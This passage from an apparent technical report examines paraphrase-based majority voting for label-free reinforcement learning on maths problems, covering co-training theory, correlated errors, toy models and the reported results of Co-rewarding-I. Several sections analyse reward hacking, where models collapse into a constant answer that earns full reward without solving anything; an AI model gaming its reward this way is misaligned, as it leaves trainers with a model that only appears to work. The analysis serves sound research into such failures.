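In another original problem, a man is hired for 20 days. He earns $60 for each day he works, loses $30 for each day he misses, and ends up with $660. If he misses d days, then 60(20 − d) − 30d = 660, so d = 6. In the paraphrase, a contractor earns $60 for each day the job is on time and pays a $30 fine for each day of delay, which gives the same equation and answer.

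A small error in the paraphrase would change the answer. Suppose the contractor in the paraphrase instead earns $60 a day for all 20 days, minus a $30 fine for each day of delay. The contractor is now paid for the days of delay too, so the equation becomes 60 × 20 − 30d = 660 and the answer is 18. The new question is clear and solvable, and it contains the same four numbers as the original.

Now suppose the model is good at such problems. Seven of its eight rollouts on the original end in 6 and one in 18, while seven of eight on the faulty paraphrase end in 18 and one in 6. Each vote is correct for the question the model read. But after the swap, the original is labelled 18, so its one wrong rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and its seven correct ones get about −0.38 each. The paraphrase is labelled 6, and its rollouts are misjudged in the same way. All sixteen rewards are wrong, but would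 have been right if each view had been labelled by its own vote.

Ordinary voting errors are most likely on questions that are hard for the model, whereas a faulty paraphrase does harm on questions that the model usually answers correctly. The correct answer to each version wins its vote, but the model still makes occasional mistakes, and those that match the false label are rewarded. If the model answered both versions correctly every time, all the rewards would be 0 and the update would be harmless. The faulty pair also stays in the dataset, so it can produce the wrong label on each of the roughly three to four passes that a MATH run makes through the data.

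A change in the form of the answer can have the same effect. If the original asks for a speed in miles per hour and the paraphrase asks for it in miles per minute, the correct answers might be 45 and 0.75. A program that compares only the final numbers would count them as disagreeing.

Discarding every pair on which the votes disagree would remove many pairs in which the rewriter changed the question, but it would also remove those the method is meant to correct, in which the model made a mistake on one wording. The program cannot distinguish the two kinds because it has only the winning answers, which differ in both.

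### How often a paraphrase changes the question

Zhang and colleagues report that the rewriting succeeded for 7,498 of 7,500 MATH questions, or 99.97 per cent. This shows that the rewriter almost always produced a usable question, but not that the answer stayed the same.

They also had a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, score how far the paraphrases differed from the originals. On MATH, the paraphrases scored 4.9 per cent higher for background richness, 4.8 per cent for vocabulary complexity and 9.1 per cent for sentence complexity. The differences were smaller on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 competition problems. These scores describe the style of the questions, not their answers.

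As evidence that the paraphrases are good, the paper reports that single-view voting works about as well on the paraphrases alone as on the originals alone. But that test cannot detect whether a paraphrase changed the answer. Single-view voting labels each paraphrase by its own vote, so a paraphrase with a different answer is just as useful for training as the original, as long as it is solvable. The answers have to match only when the vote on one wording is used to label the other. A direct check would be to solve the paraphrases of a sample of MATH questions independently and compare the results with the known answers to the originals.

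One measured error rate for paraphrasing comes from robotics. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score its progress toward a written goal. They kept the robot's behaviour fixed and varied the wording of the goal, so they needed paraphrases with the same meaning. In a sample of 210 candidate paraphrases, 25 (about 12 per cent) were judged by at least one of two human annotators to have changed the meaning.

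To remove such errors, Jeung and colleagues had three language models check every candidate and rejected it if any of them found a difference in meaning. In the sample, this filter rejected 24 of the 25 paraphrases that the annotators had flagged and 17 that they had accepted. Of the 169 that passed, the annotators had flagged only one.

The 12 per cent figure may not apply to mathematics. A robot instruction is usually a short sentence, and a difference that matters there, such as dropping the word "slowly", has no close equivalent in an equation. A mathematics problem also contains more quantities and conditions that a rewriter can alter. The filter is easier to transfer, because it only checks whether two texts mean the same thing and needs no answer key. It discarded about a fifth of the candidates in this sample.

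The robotics results also suggest that paraphrases should not be too close to the original. Jeung and colleagues counted how often a model gave the same robot behaviour both a failing and a passing score under different wordings. For GPT-5.1, this happened in 15 per cent of cases when the paraphrases only replaced words with synonyms, and in 30 per cent when they described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse. Most of the other general-purpose models were also less consistent with the second kind of paraphrase.

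If reasoning models respond similarly to wording, a paraphrase that only replaces words with synonyms will often produce the same vote as the original, in which case exchanging the votes changes nothing. This favours an instruction like the one given to Qwen3-32B, which requires a new scenario, but a new scenario also gives the rewriter more chances to change a condition.

### Views other than paraphrases

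Any change to a question that preserves the correct answer could supply a second view. Zhang and colleagues mention reordering and reformatting, but their experiments use rewrites by a language model.

Translation leaves a numerical answer unchanged, but if the model is weaker in the second language, the swap means that questions in its stronger language get the less accurate labels. With multiple-choice questions, the trainer can reorder the options, but the program must compare the content of the chosen options and not their letters. Suppose a model always chooses B, which is 15 in the original and 12 in the reordered version. The original is then labelled 12, which none of its rollouts chose, so they all get a reward of 0. If the program compared letters, they would all get the full reward. Paraphrasing an open question doesn't prevent this kind of hacking, because a model that always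 answers 1 gives the same answer to both wordings and gets the full reward.

A guided prompt leaves the question as it is and adds a hint. In *LenGuard-GPC*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use guided prompts to train a vision-language model on spatial puzzles, such as deciding from photographs taken at different angles which of two objects is closer to a window. They call this multi-view reasoning, using "view" to mean a camera position. In this report's sense, the two views are the standard prompt and the same prompt with a one-sentence hint that GPT-5.3-Chat wrote for each training example.

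The method involves no vote and no pseudo-label. The model generates its rollouts from the standard prompt only. The trainer then feeds each finished response back through the model twice, once after the standard prompt and once after the guided one, and compares the model's predictions for every next token. For token t, the difference is the KL divergence D_t between the two sets of predicted probabilities. The consistency reward is

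r_KL = −(D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T)

where T is the length of the response in tokens. A response gets a higher reward if the hint would have changed the model's predictions less along the way. Since the responses already exist, the second view requires extra computation but no extra rollouts, unlike in Co-rewarding-I.

Because the penalty adds up over tokens, the model can also raise this reward by writing less, as it could with the probability reward that He and colleagues tested. To discourage this, Tao and colleagues add a length bonus. The bonus is zero below a minimum length, rises gradually above it, then stays constant up to a maximum length, beyond which it drops to zero. They chose a gradual rise because a flat bonus could lead the model to stop as soon as it reached the minimum length.

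They report higher accuracy and shorter responses than with ordinary GRPO on six benchmarks. Their total reward also includes a score for matching the known correct answer, so these results are not evidence for label-free training. The consistency term alone could favour a vague description of the photographs if the hint hardly affects how the model would continue it. The score for correct answers also rewards the model for solving the puzzle.

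## When both wordings share the same mistake

Cross-view voting can correct a mistake only when the model answers the two wordings differently. If both votes give the same wrong answer, swapping the labels has no effect. The value of a second wording therefore depends on how often the model makes the same mistake on both. Computer scientists studied this problem in the late 1990s for *co-training*, an earlier method of learning from two views.

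### The conditions behind co-training

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) trained two classifiers to recognise course home pages among 1,051 university web pages, starting with labels for only 12. Each classifier used a different view of a page, either the words on it or the words in links pointing to it. In each round, each classifier labelled the few new pages it was most confident about and added them to a shared training set. After 30 rounds, the two classifiers combined had an error rate of 5.0 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent when trained on the 12 labelled pages alone.

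The theory behind the method assumes that each view is enough on its own to determine the correct label, and that the views are *conditionally independent* given the label. Among course pages, for example, the words on a page must not help predict the words in the links.

Blum and Mitchell proved that, under these conditions, unlabelled pairs can turn a predictor slightly better than chance into an accurate one if the learning algorithm tolerates random label errors. The weak predictor labels each pair using the first view, and the algorithm then trains on the second view with those labels. Many of the labels are wrong, but the errors are unrelated to the content of the second view, so they average out over enough examples. If the two views were identical, the algorithm might learn nothing from the pairs.

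Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, showed that under the same independence assumption, agreement on unlabelled data limits how wrong the classifiers can be. If the label is the only connection between the views, two classifiers that read different views can agree often only by tracking the label. Let d_i be how often the first classifier gives another label when the second gives label i, and let ε_i be an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. With high probability, the first classifier's error rate on examples whose true label is i is at most

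(d_i + ε_i) ÷ (1 − 2d_i − 2ε_i)

With 10 per cent disagreement and an allowance of one percentage point, the limit is about 14 per cent. Computing it requires no true labels.

The guarantee holds only up to a renaming of the labels, because two classifiers that both swap "course page" and "other page" agree as well as two correct ones. It also requires the classifiers to agree more often than they disagree for each label, and to have enough examples of each. Two classifiers that always answer "course page" agree perfectly, but they never assign the other label, so the guarantee does not apply to them. In mathematics, the labels are all the final answers that can occur, and many occur only a few times in a dataset, so the requirement would be hard to meet even if the views were independent.

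Blum and Mitchell had already noted the constant answer in a footnote. With two labels and independent views, only four pairs of classifiers agree on every example: the correct pair, the pair that reverses every label, and the two pairs that always give one label. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) describes a later version of this theory, in which learners usually use unlabelled data to rule out hypotheses that fit the data poorly, then use labelled data to select among the rest. Cross-view voting has no labelled data for the second step, so it relies on what the model has already learned, which serves the same role as Blum and Mitchell's weak predictor.

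### Why paraphrases fail the independence condition

A correct paraphrase meets the first condition because either wording contains everything needed to solve the problem. It fails the second because the rewriter produces it from the original. Even among problems whose answer is 6, someone who has read the original about a man hired for 20 days already knows most of what the paraphrase about the contractor contains, including its four numbers and its equation.

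The same model also reads both wordings. Blum and Mitchell found it somewhat plausible that a web page and the links to it are independent, because different people usually write them, though they said their theorem made this assumption look less plausible. Dasgupta and colleagues called the assumption at best approximately true in practice. Paraphrase voting has neither separate authors nor separate classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its labels still depend partly on the model being trained.

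A calculation shows how much the dependence matters. Suppose that there are two possible answers and that the vote on each wording is wrong for 30 per cent of questions. If the errors have correlation ρ, both votes are wrong with probability

0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7

Both votes fail 9 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and 25.8 per cent of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The 0.8 is only an illustration. Measuring the real correlation would require counting how often both votes fail on questions with known answers.

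| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both votes right | 49% | 65.8% |
| Votes disagree | 42% | 8.4% |
| Both votes wrong | 9% | 25.8% |
| Share of agreeing pairs that are wrong | 15.5% | 28.2% |

When errors are correlated, the votes agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. A trainer who saw 8.4 per cent disagreement and assumed that the votes had independent errors and equal error rates would conclude that each vote was wrong about 4.4 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 30 per cent.

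More paraphrases would help little. Averaging n equally correlated votes cancels errors only as well as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between any two votes. At a correlation of 0.8, two wordings are equivalent to 1.11 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 1.22.

The two-answer case is slightly pessimistic, because two wrong votes on an open question may give different answers. If one wording leads the model to 12 and the other to 18, few rollouts match the swapped labels, so neither mistake is rewarded reliably. The harm comes from a *shared error*, a wrong answer that the model prefers in both views.

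### A toy model of two views that disagree

The following toy model, which is this reference's own, shows what swapping does over repeated updates while the two votes disagree. The earlier estimate of which vote would change first was based on GRPO's advantages, which push the two views by different amounts. Here, each update multiplies the odds of the labelled answer by the same factor m in both views, as a completed step does in the one-view theorem. There are only two answers, every vote reflects the model's true probabilities, and each view has its own parameters.

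Let o₁ and o₂ be the odds of the right answer in the two views. Suppose the first view favours the wrong answer, so o₁ is below 1, and the second favours the right one, so o₂ is above 1. The first view gets the right label and its odds rise to m·o₁. The second gets the wrong label and its odds fall to o₂ ÷ m. The product of the two stays the same:

(m · o₁) × (o₂ ÷ m) = o₁ · o₂

While the votes disagree, swapping moves confidence from one view to the other without increasing the total. The table shows three starting points with m = 2.

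| Share of right answers in each view | Starting odds | Product | Odds after one update | Votes after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/8 and 6/8 | 0.60 and 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.20 and 1.50 | Both right |
| 2/8 and 5/8 | 0.33 and 1.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 and 0.83 | Both wrong |
| 4/9 and 3/5 | 0.80 and 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.60 and 0.75 | Still disagree, with sides reversed |

In the first two cases, the more confident view determines the result, whether it is right or wrong, as in the earlier estimate. In the third, the votes switch. The next update returns the odds to 0.80 and 1.50, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

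A cycle requires both views to be within a factor of m of even odds, so smaller updates make a cycle less likely. With m = 1.1, the third starting point reaches two right votes after three updates.

If there is no cycle, the product of the odds decides the outcome. It exceeds 1 exactly when the two shares of right answers add up to more than 1, which is also the condition for the right answer to win a pooled vote. With two possible answers, swapping therefore ends on the same answer that pooling both wordings' rollouts would have picked at the start. Blum and Mitchell's combined classifier used the same rule, since it multiplied the probabilities from the two views. They justified this by assuming independence, but two paraphrases provide partly repeated evidence, which the rule counts as if it were new.

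Once both votes agree, each update multiplies the right answer's odds in both views by m if the votes are right and divides them by m if the votes are wrong, just as in single-view voting. An error shared by both views therefore only grows. If the right answer starts with 3/8 of the rollouts in one view and 2/8 in the other, three updates with m = 2 reduce its shares to about 7 and 4 per cent.

In the toy model's example with 30 per cent errors, single-view voting leaves 30 per cent of the labels wrong. At best, swapping settles every disagreement in favour of the right answer. This reduces the wrong labels to 9 per cent if the errors are independent, but only to 25.8 per cent if their correlation is 0.8. In both cases, swapping does worse than single-view voting if it settles fewer than half of the disagreements correctly.

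The toy model leaves out shared weights and sampling noise. With shared weights, the two updates from a disagreement partly cancel, while those from an agreement add up. Shared errors may therefore affect training more, relative to disagreements, than they do in the toy model.

Sampling noise would probably break the cycles, because the votes would eventually agree by chance and push both views the same way. The noise would also sometimes let the less confident view win.

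### Three kinds of shortcut

A shortcut here is any way for the model to make its answers agree without solving the problem. The effect of cross-view voting on a shortcut depends on how much of the shortcut still works when the problem is reworded.

Some shortcuts depend on one wording. Suppose a problem asks how many positive integers less than 20 are divisible by 4. The correct answer is 4, but the model tends to include 20 and answers 5. A paraphrase about rooms numbered from 1 to 19 gives it no reason to make that mistake. Unlike single-view voting, cross-view voting can filter out this kind of error, but only if the model is more confident on the wording it understands, as in the toy model.

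Rewording a problem does not correct a model's misconceptions about the subject. Suppose a cyclist rides to a town at 30 kilometres per hour and back along the same road at 60. The average speed is 40, because the slower leg takes twice as long, but a model that averages the two numbers gets 45. The paraphrase describes a typist who types the first half of a document at 30 words per minute and the second half at 60. The answer is still 40, and the same misconception leads to 45. If 45 wins the vote for both wordings, cross-view voting makes this wrong answer the label for both.

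Zhang and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep the mathematical logic of the question, which makes such errors likely to survive. Rewording may remove a mistake that came from misreading a particular sentence, but a mistake in the logic can usually be repeated in the new scenario.

The third kind of shortcut is the constant answer, which earns the full reward on both wordings. No paraphrase can expose it, since the model ignores the question.

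### Is a constant answer harder to reach?

Zhang and colleagues argue that agreement across paraphrases implicitly makes trivial solutions harder to reach, though they do not claim to have removed them. Their example of a trivial solution is an arbitrary answer that is consistent on a single input. The argument is convincing for answers tied to one wording but weaker for a constant answer, which wins the vote on every wording.

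A case study in the Co-rewarding paper shows how a constant answer can arise. The problem asks for m + n, where m/n is a nested fraction in its lowest terms. A model trained with single-view voting correctly works out that m = 109, n = 33 and m + n = 142, but then gives 0, the answer that earned the reward. The model trained with Co-rewarding-I answers 142, but one example cannot show whether the method prevented the shortcut or training had not yet produced it.

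The earlier calculation of how a constant answer spreads allows a more direct test. If a fraction q of rollouts ignore the question and answer 1, then under single-view voting 1 wins once q exceeds s ÷ (1 + s), where s is the previous favourite's share. If the favourite is the same on both wordings, with a share of 60 per cent on the original and 30 per cent on the paraphrase, the constant answer wins on the paraphrase once q exceeds about 23 per cent and on the original once q exceeds 37.5 per cent.

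Under swapping, the toy model applies to the odds of the favourite against 1. Apart from cycles, the constant answer takes over both wordings once

q > √(s₁ · s₂) ÷ (1 + √(s₁ · s₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the two shares. In the example, this happens at about 30 per cent. The paraphrase resists longer than it would under single-view voting, but the original gives way sooner. If the model is equally sure of its answer on both wordings, the threshold does not change.

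Swapping could still delay the start of a collapse. A constant answer would first take over on wordings where the model's answers are most scattered, and pairing such a wording with an easier one raises the threshold for takeover where it is lowest. The delay would be largest where the wordings differ most in difficulty. It requires the model to keep giving confident answers to at least one wording, which is less likely on hard questions. This could explain why Co-rewarding-I stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on the competition problems of DAPO-14k, but so could other differences between the datasets.

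The constant answer also remains optimal however many questions the dataset contains. Blum and Mitchell represent co-training data as a graph in which each line joins the two views of one example. Examples that share a view, such as two web pages with identical text, are connected, and all examples in a connected part of the graph must have the same label. One known label can therefore determine many others. Paraphrase voting produces a separate pair for each question, made up of the original and its paraphrase, so the 7,500 MATH questions form about 7,500 unconnected parts. The reward requires agreement within each pair but does not restrict how the answers to different questions relate. Answering 1 to every pair therefore still earns the maximum reward, as it does under single-view voting.

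### When wrong votes still improve the model

The earlier single-problem experiments showed that reinforcing a wrong answer to one question can improve the answer to another. He and colleagues also found gains when almost all the votes in a training set were wrong. They sampled 64 responses to each DAPO problem and selected 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40 per cent of the votes. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on these problems with single-view voting. In a few early steps, one or two of the 32 votes matched the true answer, but after 100 steps none did. The model became increasingly consistent in its wrong answers, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

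He and colleagues attribute the absence of collapse to the small size of the training set. In a separate comparison, they trained on randomly chosen subsets of different sizes for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and led to reward hacking with 512 or more. At the end, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. They suggest that the model memorises answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. This could explain why accuracy did not fall, but not why it rose on competitions outside the training set.

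Wilson, Huang and Huang propose an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026). Each update combines contributions from a whole batch of questions and applies them to shared parameters. In the two Qwen3 models they measured, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution caused at most 0.38 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions caused the rest. A wrong label therefore has little effect by itself, and the damage depends on whether the wrong labels in a batch push the model in the same direction.

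To measure this, Wilson and colleagues computed two updates from the same responses, one using the majority vote and one using the true answers. They divided the difference into *shrinkage*, a change in how far the update moves in the correct direction, and *misdirection*, movement at right angles to it. Let R be the size of the misdirection relative to the correct update. They derive

R² = ε · (s_e² ÷ s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) ÷ (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

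Here B is the number of questions in the batch, ε is the fraction with a wrong label, s_e is the typical size of a wrong label's sideways push, and ρ_e is the average alignment between such pushes on different questions. The corresponding quantities for the contributions from true answers are s_g and ρ_g.

Suppose 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, both kinds of contribution are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to a value Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated, so that ρ_e is 0, misdirection is 0.22 in a batch of 256 questions and 0.08 in a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as closely aligned as the true contributions, misdirection is 0.35 in the smaller batch and 0.31 in the larger one. Unrelated errors average out as the batch grows, but related errors keep misdirection from falling below 0.30 in this example, however large the batch.

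Wilson and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by corrupting true rewards in two ways. They reversed some at random and others by applying the same rule to every question, which reversed the rewards for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the cosine between each expected update and the correct one. A cosine of 1 means the two have the same direction, and estimates slightly above 1 come from sampling error.

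| Source of the reward | Wrong rewards | Estimated cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random reversals | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Reversals by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Random reversals | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Reversals by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Systematic mistakes ruined the direction of the update, while random mistakes at the same error rate left it intact. The majority vote's errors behaved like random ones. In the first training batch of a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. By a first-order estimate, the batch update based on votes still raised the expected true reward on 82 per cent of them.

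The model also improved on problems outside its training data. Among the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of these, or 20 per cent. Resampling alone would have changed about 7 per cent. On the other 68 problems, 3 went from right to wrong. The earlier finding that Qwen models can learn from fixed labels when 70 per cent of them are wrong fits the same explanation.

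These results cover the start of training better than its end. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for 26 steps, while the constant answers described earlier appeared after hundreds. Even within 20 steps, training on true answers raised majority accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7 to 84.5 per cent, while training on votes raised it only to 77.2 per cent. The researchers also compared errors from different updates over nine steps and found that the errors were slightly aligned and accumulated somewhat faster than unrelated errors would.

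The main comparison also excludes questions on which every response was right or every response was wrong, because the true answers produce no update on them, although the vote often does. Including these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base barely changed the average direction but raised misdirection within the batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

Some of the early improvement may have come from formatting. When Wilson and colleagues trained on true answers, the share of responses with a readable final answer rose from 67 to 84 per cent in the first eight steps. Training on majority votes can also improve formatting, because a response without a readable answer gets no reward even when the majority answer is wrong. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models can improve with rewards unrelated to correctness. He and colleagues also used a Qwen model, so their result with 32 wrong majorities does not establish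 that the model got better at mathematics by learning from its mistakes.

Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when training repeats the same questions, but He and colleagues repeated 32 problems hundreds of times without a collapse. The earlier explanation for small training sets, that updates stop once the votes are unanimous, may apply here too. Larger datasets keep supplying questions on which the rollouts still disagree.

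In paraphrase voting, the correlation of errors between wordings therefore determines whether the swap can correct a label, and their correlation across questions determines how far the remaining wrong labels redirect the model. When both wordings share an error on only one question, the model learns the wrong answer to that question, but this may do little harm elsewhere. A habit such as averaging two rates could do more harm because it produces similar errors on many questions. Giving the same answer to every question is the extreme case, because every label then rewards the same final number.

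Swapping votes affects only errors that differ between wordings. Many of these errors are probably specific to one question and would have largely cancelled out within the batch anyway. Wilson and colleagues did not test paraphrase voting, but their method could be used to measure whether the errors left after a swap are more closely aligned than those of an ordinary vote.

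## Whether paraphrase voting delayed or prevented collapse

Zhang and colleagues trained six models with Co-rewarding-I on the 7,500 problems of MATH, and none suffered a sharp loss of accuracy before training ended. The same method collapsed on the 14,109 competition problems of DAPO-14k, so paraphrase voting does not always prevent reward hacking. It may prevent hacking on easier data, or the MATH runs may have ended too early to show a collapse.

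### Telling delay from prevention

Cross-view voting delays collapse if a run that uses it collapses later than a single-view run with the same model, data and settings, and it prevents collapse if the run never collapses. No experiment can fully establish prevention, because a model that is stable at step 220 might still collapse at step 400. A run that stays stable for several times as long as the single-view run took to collapse would be good evidence. Ideally, it would continue until almost every group of rollouts is unanimous and the reward produces few further updates, with accuracy and the number of distinct answers per batch still high.

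Delaying collapse is useful if it lets the model reach a higher peak accuracy first. A lower learning rate, for example, can delay collapse without this benefit, because it slows all of training and the model reaches the same peak later. Co-rewarding-I also samples twice as many rollouts per step as single-view voting on the original questions, so a fair comparison should report each method's accuracy at the same total number of rollouts.

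### Stable for 220 steps

Zhang and colleagues compared Co-rewarding-I with training on true answers and with three label-free rewards: single-view voting, self-certainty and low entropy. The six models were Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The runs lasted 170 to 220 steps on MATH and 300 to 330 on DAPO-14k. At 128 problems per step, that is 2.9 to 3.8 passes through MATH and 2.7 to 3.0 through DAPO-14k.

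Self-certainty and entropy collapsed quickly in every setting. Single-view voting collapsed in several settings, including some on MATH where Co-rewarding-I did not. For three of the models, the researchers tracked the accuracy of the voted labels on 500 MATH training problems, 100 from each of the five difficulty levels. Under single-view voting, accuracy peaked early and then fell sharply, mostly on the harder problems. Under Co-rewarding-I, the labels from both wordings stayed accurate at every level.

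This is the best evidence that the second wording at least delays collapse. The models and original questions were the same, but the single-view labels deteriorated over a period when the cross-view labels did not. The larger losses on hard problems also fit the earlier calculation that a constant answer first wins on problems where the model's answers are most scattered.

The evidence for prevention is much weaker. All six MATH runs stayed stable, but this would still have a probability of about 5 per cent if each run had a 39 per cent chance of collapsing before it ended. The six runs are therefore compatible with a collapse rate of one in three.

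Single-view voting can also last longer than these runs did. With the most stable settings that He and colleagues found, it collapsed only after about 1,000 steps, or 64,000 questions counting repeats. The longest MATH run with Co-rewarding-I covered about 28,000 questions. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the batch sizes and datasets differ, but they show that single-view voting can stay stable for 220 steps when tuned for stability.

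On DAPO-14k, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from single-view voting rose briefly, then fell to almost zero. Co-rewarding-I collapsed too. Zhang and colleagues plot the collapses but do not state the steps at which they began or the length of the delay. The DAPO-14k runs were at least 80 steps longer than any MATH run, so if Co-rewarding-I collapsed after step 220, the MATH runs may have stopped too soon to show a collapse. If it collapsed earlier, the difference between the datasets is a better explanation. Extending the MATH runs to 330 steps would help to distinguish these explanations.

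The summaries of the work are more positive than this result. In their ICLR abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim stable training "across various setups", and in their presentation slides they describe a framework that avoids collapse. On DAPO-14k, the variant with a slowly updated teacher avoided collapse, but paraphrase voting did not. The smoothly rising rewards on DAPO-14k described in the appendix are also from the teacher variant.

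### The KL penalty and the number of runs

A stronger KL penalty could also have made the cross-view runs look more stable. Co-rewarding-I used a coefficient of 0.005, five times the value for the teacher variants. The ICLR version does not explicitly state the coefficient for the baselines. The August 2025 version gives a single value, 0.005, in its general training settings, and its single-view scores on MATH match those in the ICLR version. The MATH baselines therefore probably used the same coefficient as Co-rewarding-I.

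This inference does not extend to DAPO-14k, which appears only in the later version. In He and colleagues' experiments, a penalty coefficient of 0.005 delayed the collapse of single-view voting by about 40 steps, or roughly a fifth of a MATH run. A mismatch of that size could create an apparent delay. But if the DAPO-14k baselines did have a weaker penalty, the mismatch favoured Co-rewarding-I, which collapsed anyway.

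Zhang and colleagues do not report error bars or how many random seeds they used. A run with another seed would sample different rollouts and could collapse at a different step, so a difference of 50 steps between two methods might be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method.

### Scores on MATH

The table shows the results of training on MATH. The first four columns of figures give percentage accuracy on MATH-500. The last two give Co-rewarding-I's lead over single-view voting, in percentage points, on GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems) and on 83 AMC problems.

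| Model | Before training | True answers | Single-view voting | Co-rewarding-I | Lead on GSM8K | Lead on AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.6 | 65.4 | 64.6 | 65.4 | +2.1 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4 | 76.4 | 74.4 | 74.6 | +5.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 57.0 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 67.6 | +1.4 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.2 | 78.6 | 77.4 | 78.8 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.4 | 82.6 | 79.8 | 81.2 | +3.9 | +2.1 |
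| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 | 50.2 | +0.7 | +3.3 |

Co-rewarding-I beat single-view voting on MATH-500 with all six models, by an average of 1.6 points. Its average lead was 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.2 on AMC. These differences are small for single runs. With Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, the 1.4-point lead on MATH-500 is seven questions, each answered once.

Some of the lead on GSM8K may come from formatting. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72.4 per cent on MATH-500 but only 27.8 per cent on GSM8K, which is much easier. The model could probably solve most of the GSM8K problems but did not format its answers as the scoring program expected. Every training method raised its GSM8K score above 80 per cent.

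In the slides, Zhang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 3.46 per cent over the best label-free baseline on these three benchmarks. This figure matches the average for three of the six models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (8.1 per cent), Qwen3-8B-Base (2.2 per cent) and Qwen3-4B-Base (0.1 per cent). Including the other three models, whose scores are in an appendix, lowers the average to about 1.8 per cent.

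Llama scored 50.2 per cent on MATH-500 after training with Co-rewarding-I and 47.0 per cent after training with the true answers. This does not show that pseudo-labels are better than true answers, because the Co-rewarding-I run used both the original and a paraphrase of each problem, while the run with true answers used only the originals. A fairer test would use the true answers with both wordings.

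The August 2025 version also claims that training does not harm the models' ability to follow instructions or answer questions in other subjects, but its results include exceptions. Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 57.3 to 48.9 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, fell from 44.8 to 40.5 per cent. Training on true answers caused similar losses in both cases, so paraphrase voting was probably not the cause.

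### Scores on harder and different data

Co-rewarding-I lost its lead over single-view voting when the training set was DAPO-14k. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 78.4 per cent on MATH-500 with Co-rewarding-I, 78.6 per cent with single-view voting and 86.6 per cent with true answers. Moving from MATH to DAPO-14k raised the score by 4.0 points with true answers but lowered it by 2.8 points with Co-rewarding-I's paraphrase voting, which widened the gap between them from 1.4 points to 8.2.

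These scores do not show how the runs ended. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a single view of DAPO-14k, its accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed from 73.4 to 2.8 per cent. Their main results table lists the 73.4, so the label-free scores on DAPO-14k appear to come from checkpoints saved before the collapse. This is probably true of Co-rewarding-I as well, since its 78.4 per cent is well above the untrained model's 72.4. If so, the table compares the methods at their best and leaves out the collapse that the second wording was supposed to prevent.

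Choosing such a checkpoint normally requires known answers. The validation set in these experiments was the MATH test set of 5,000 problems, which includes the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark. If Zhang and colleagues chose checkpoints by validation accuracy, they used known answers, including those to the benchmark problems. A trainer with only unlabelled questions could not choose checkpoints this way.

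Tests outside mathematics may not reveal the collapse either. On CRUX, a test of predicting the output of short Python functions, the single-view model scored 53.0 per cent before the collapse and 52.8 after it. Its MMLU-Pro score fell by less than one point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to put a repeated wrong answer in the final box while its reasoning stayed mostly intact. Shafayat and colleagues described a collapsed model that no longer reasoned coherently, but it had trained for 1,200 steps. The damage may spread from the answer to the reasoning as training continues.

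Results on a third dataset, the 7,000 problems of Open-RS, were mixed:

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Single-view voting | 78.0 | 84.2 | 52.0 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Co-rewarding-I | 78.2 | 92.7 | 50.6 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Single-view voting | 76.0 | 64.1 | 44.6 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Co-rewarding-I | 72.8 | 83.9 | 39.4 | 26.5 |

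Co-rewarding-I did far better on GSM8K, but the 4B model did worse on both harder mathematics benchmarks, and both models did worse on LiveCodeBench's programming problems. A model that gains 20 points on grade-school problems and loses 5 on competition problems has probably not improved at reasoning in general. Answer formatting is again a possible explanation. The supplementary training curves cover MATH and DAPO-14k but not Open-RS, so they do not show whether paraphrase voting was stable there.

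### How much the swap contributes

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH with single-view voting on the original questions, on the paraphrases, and on both together, to separate the effect of the swap from the effect of the extra questions.

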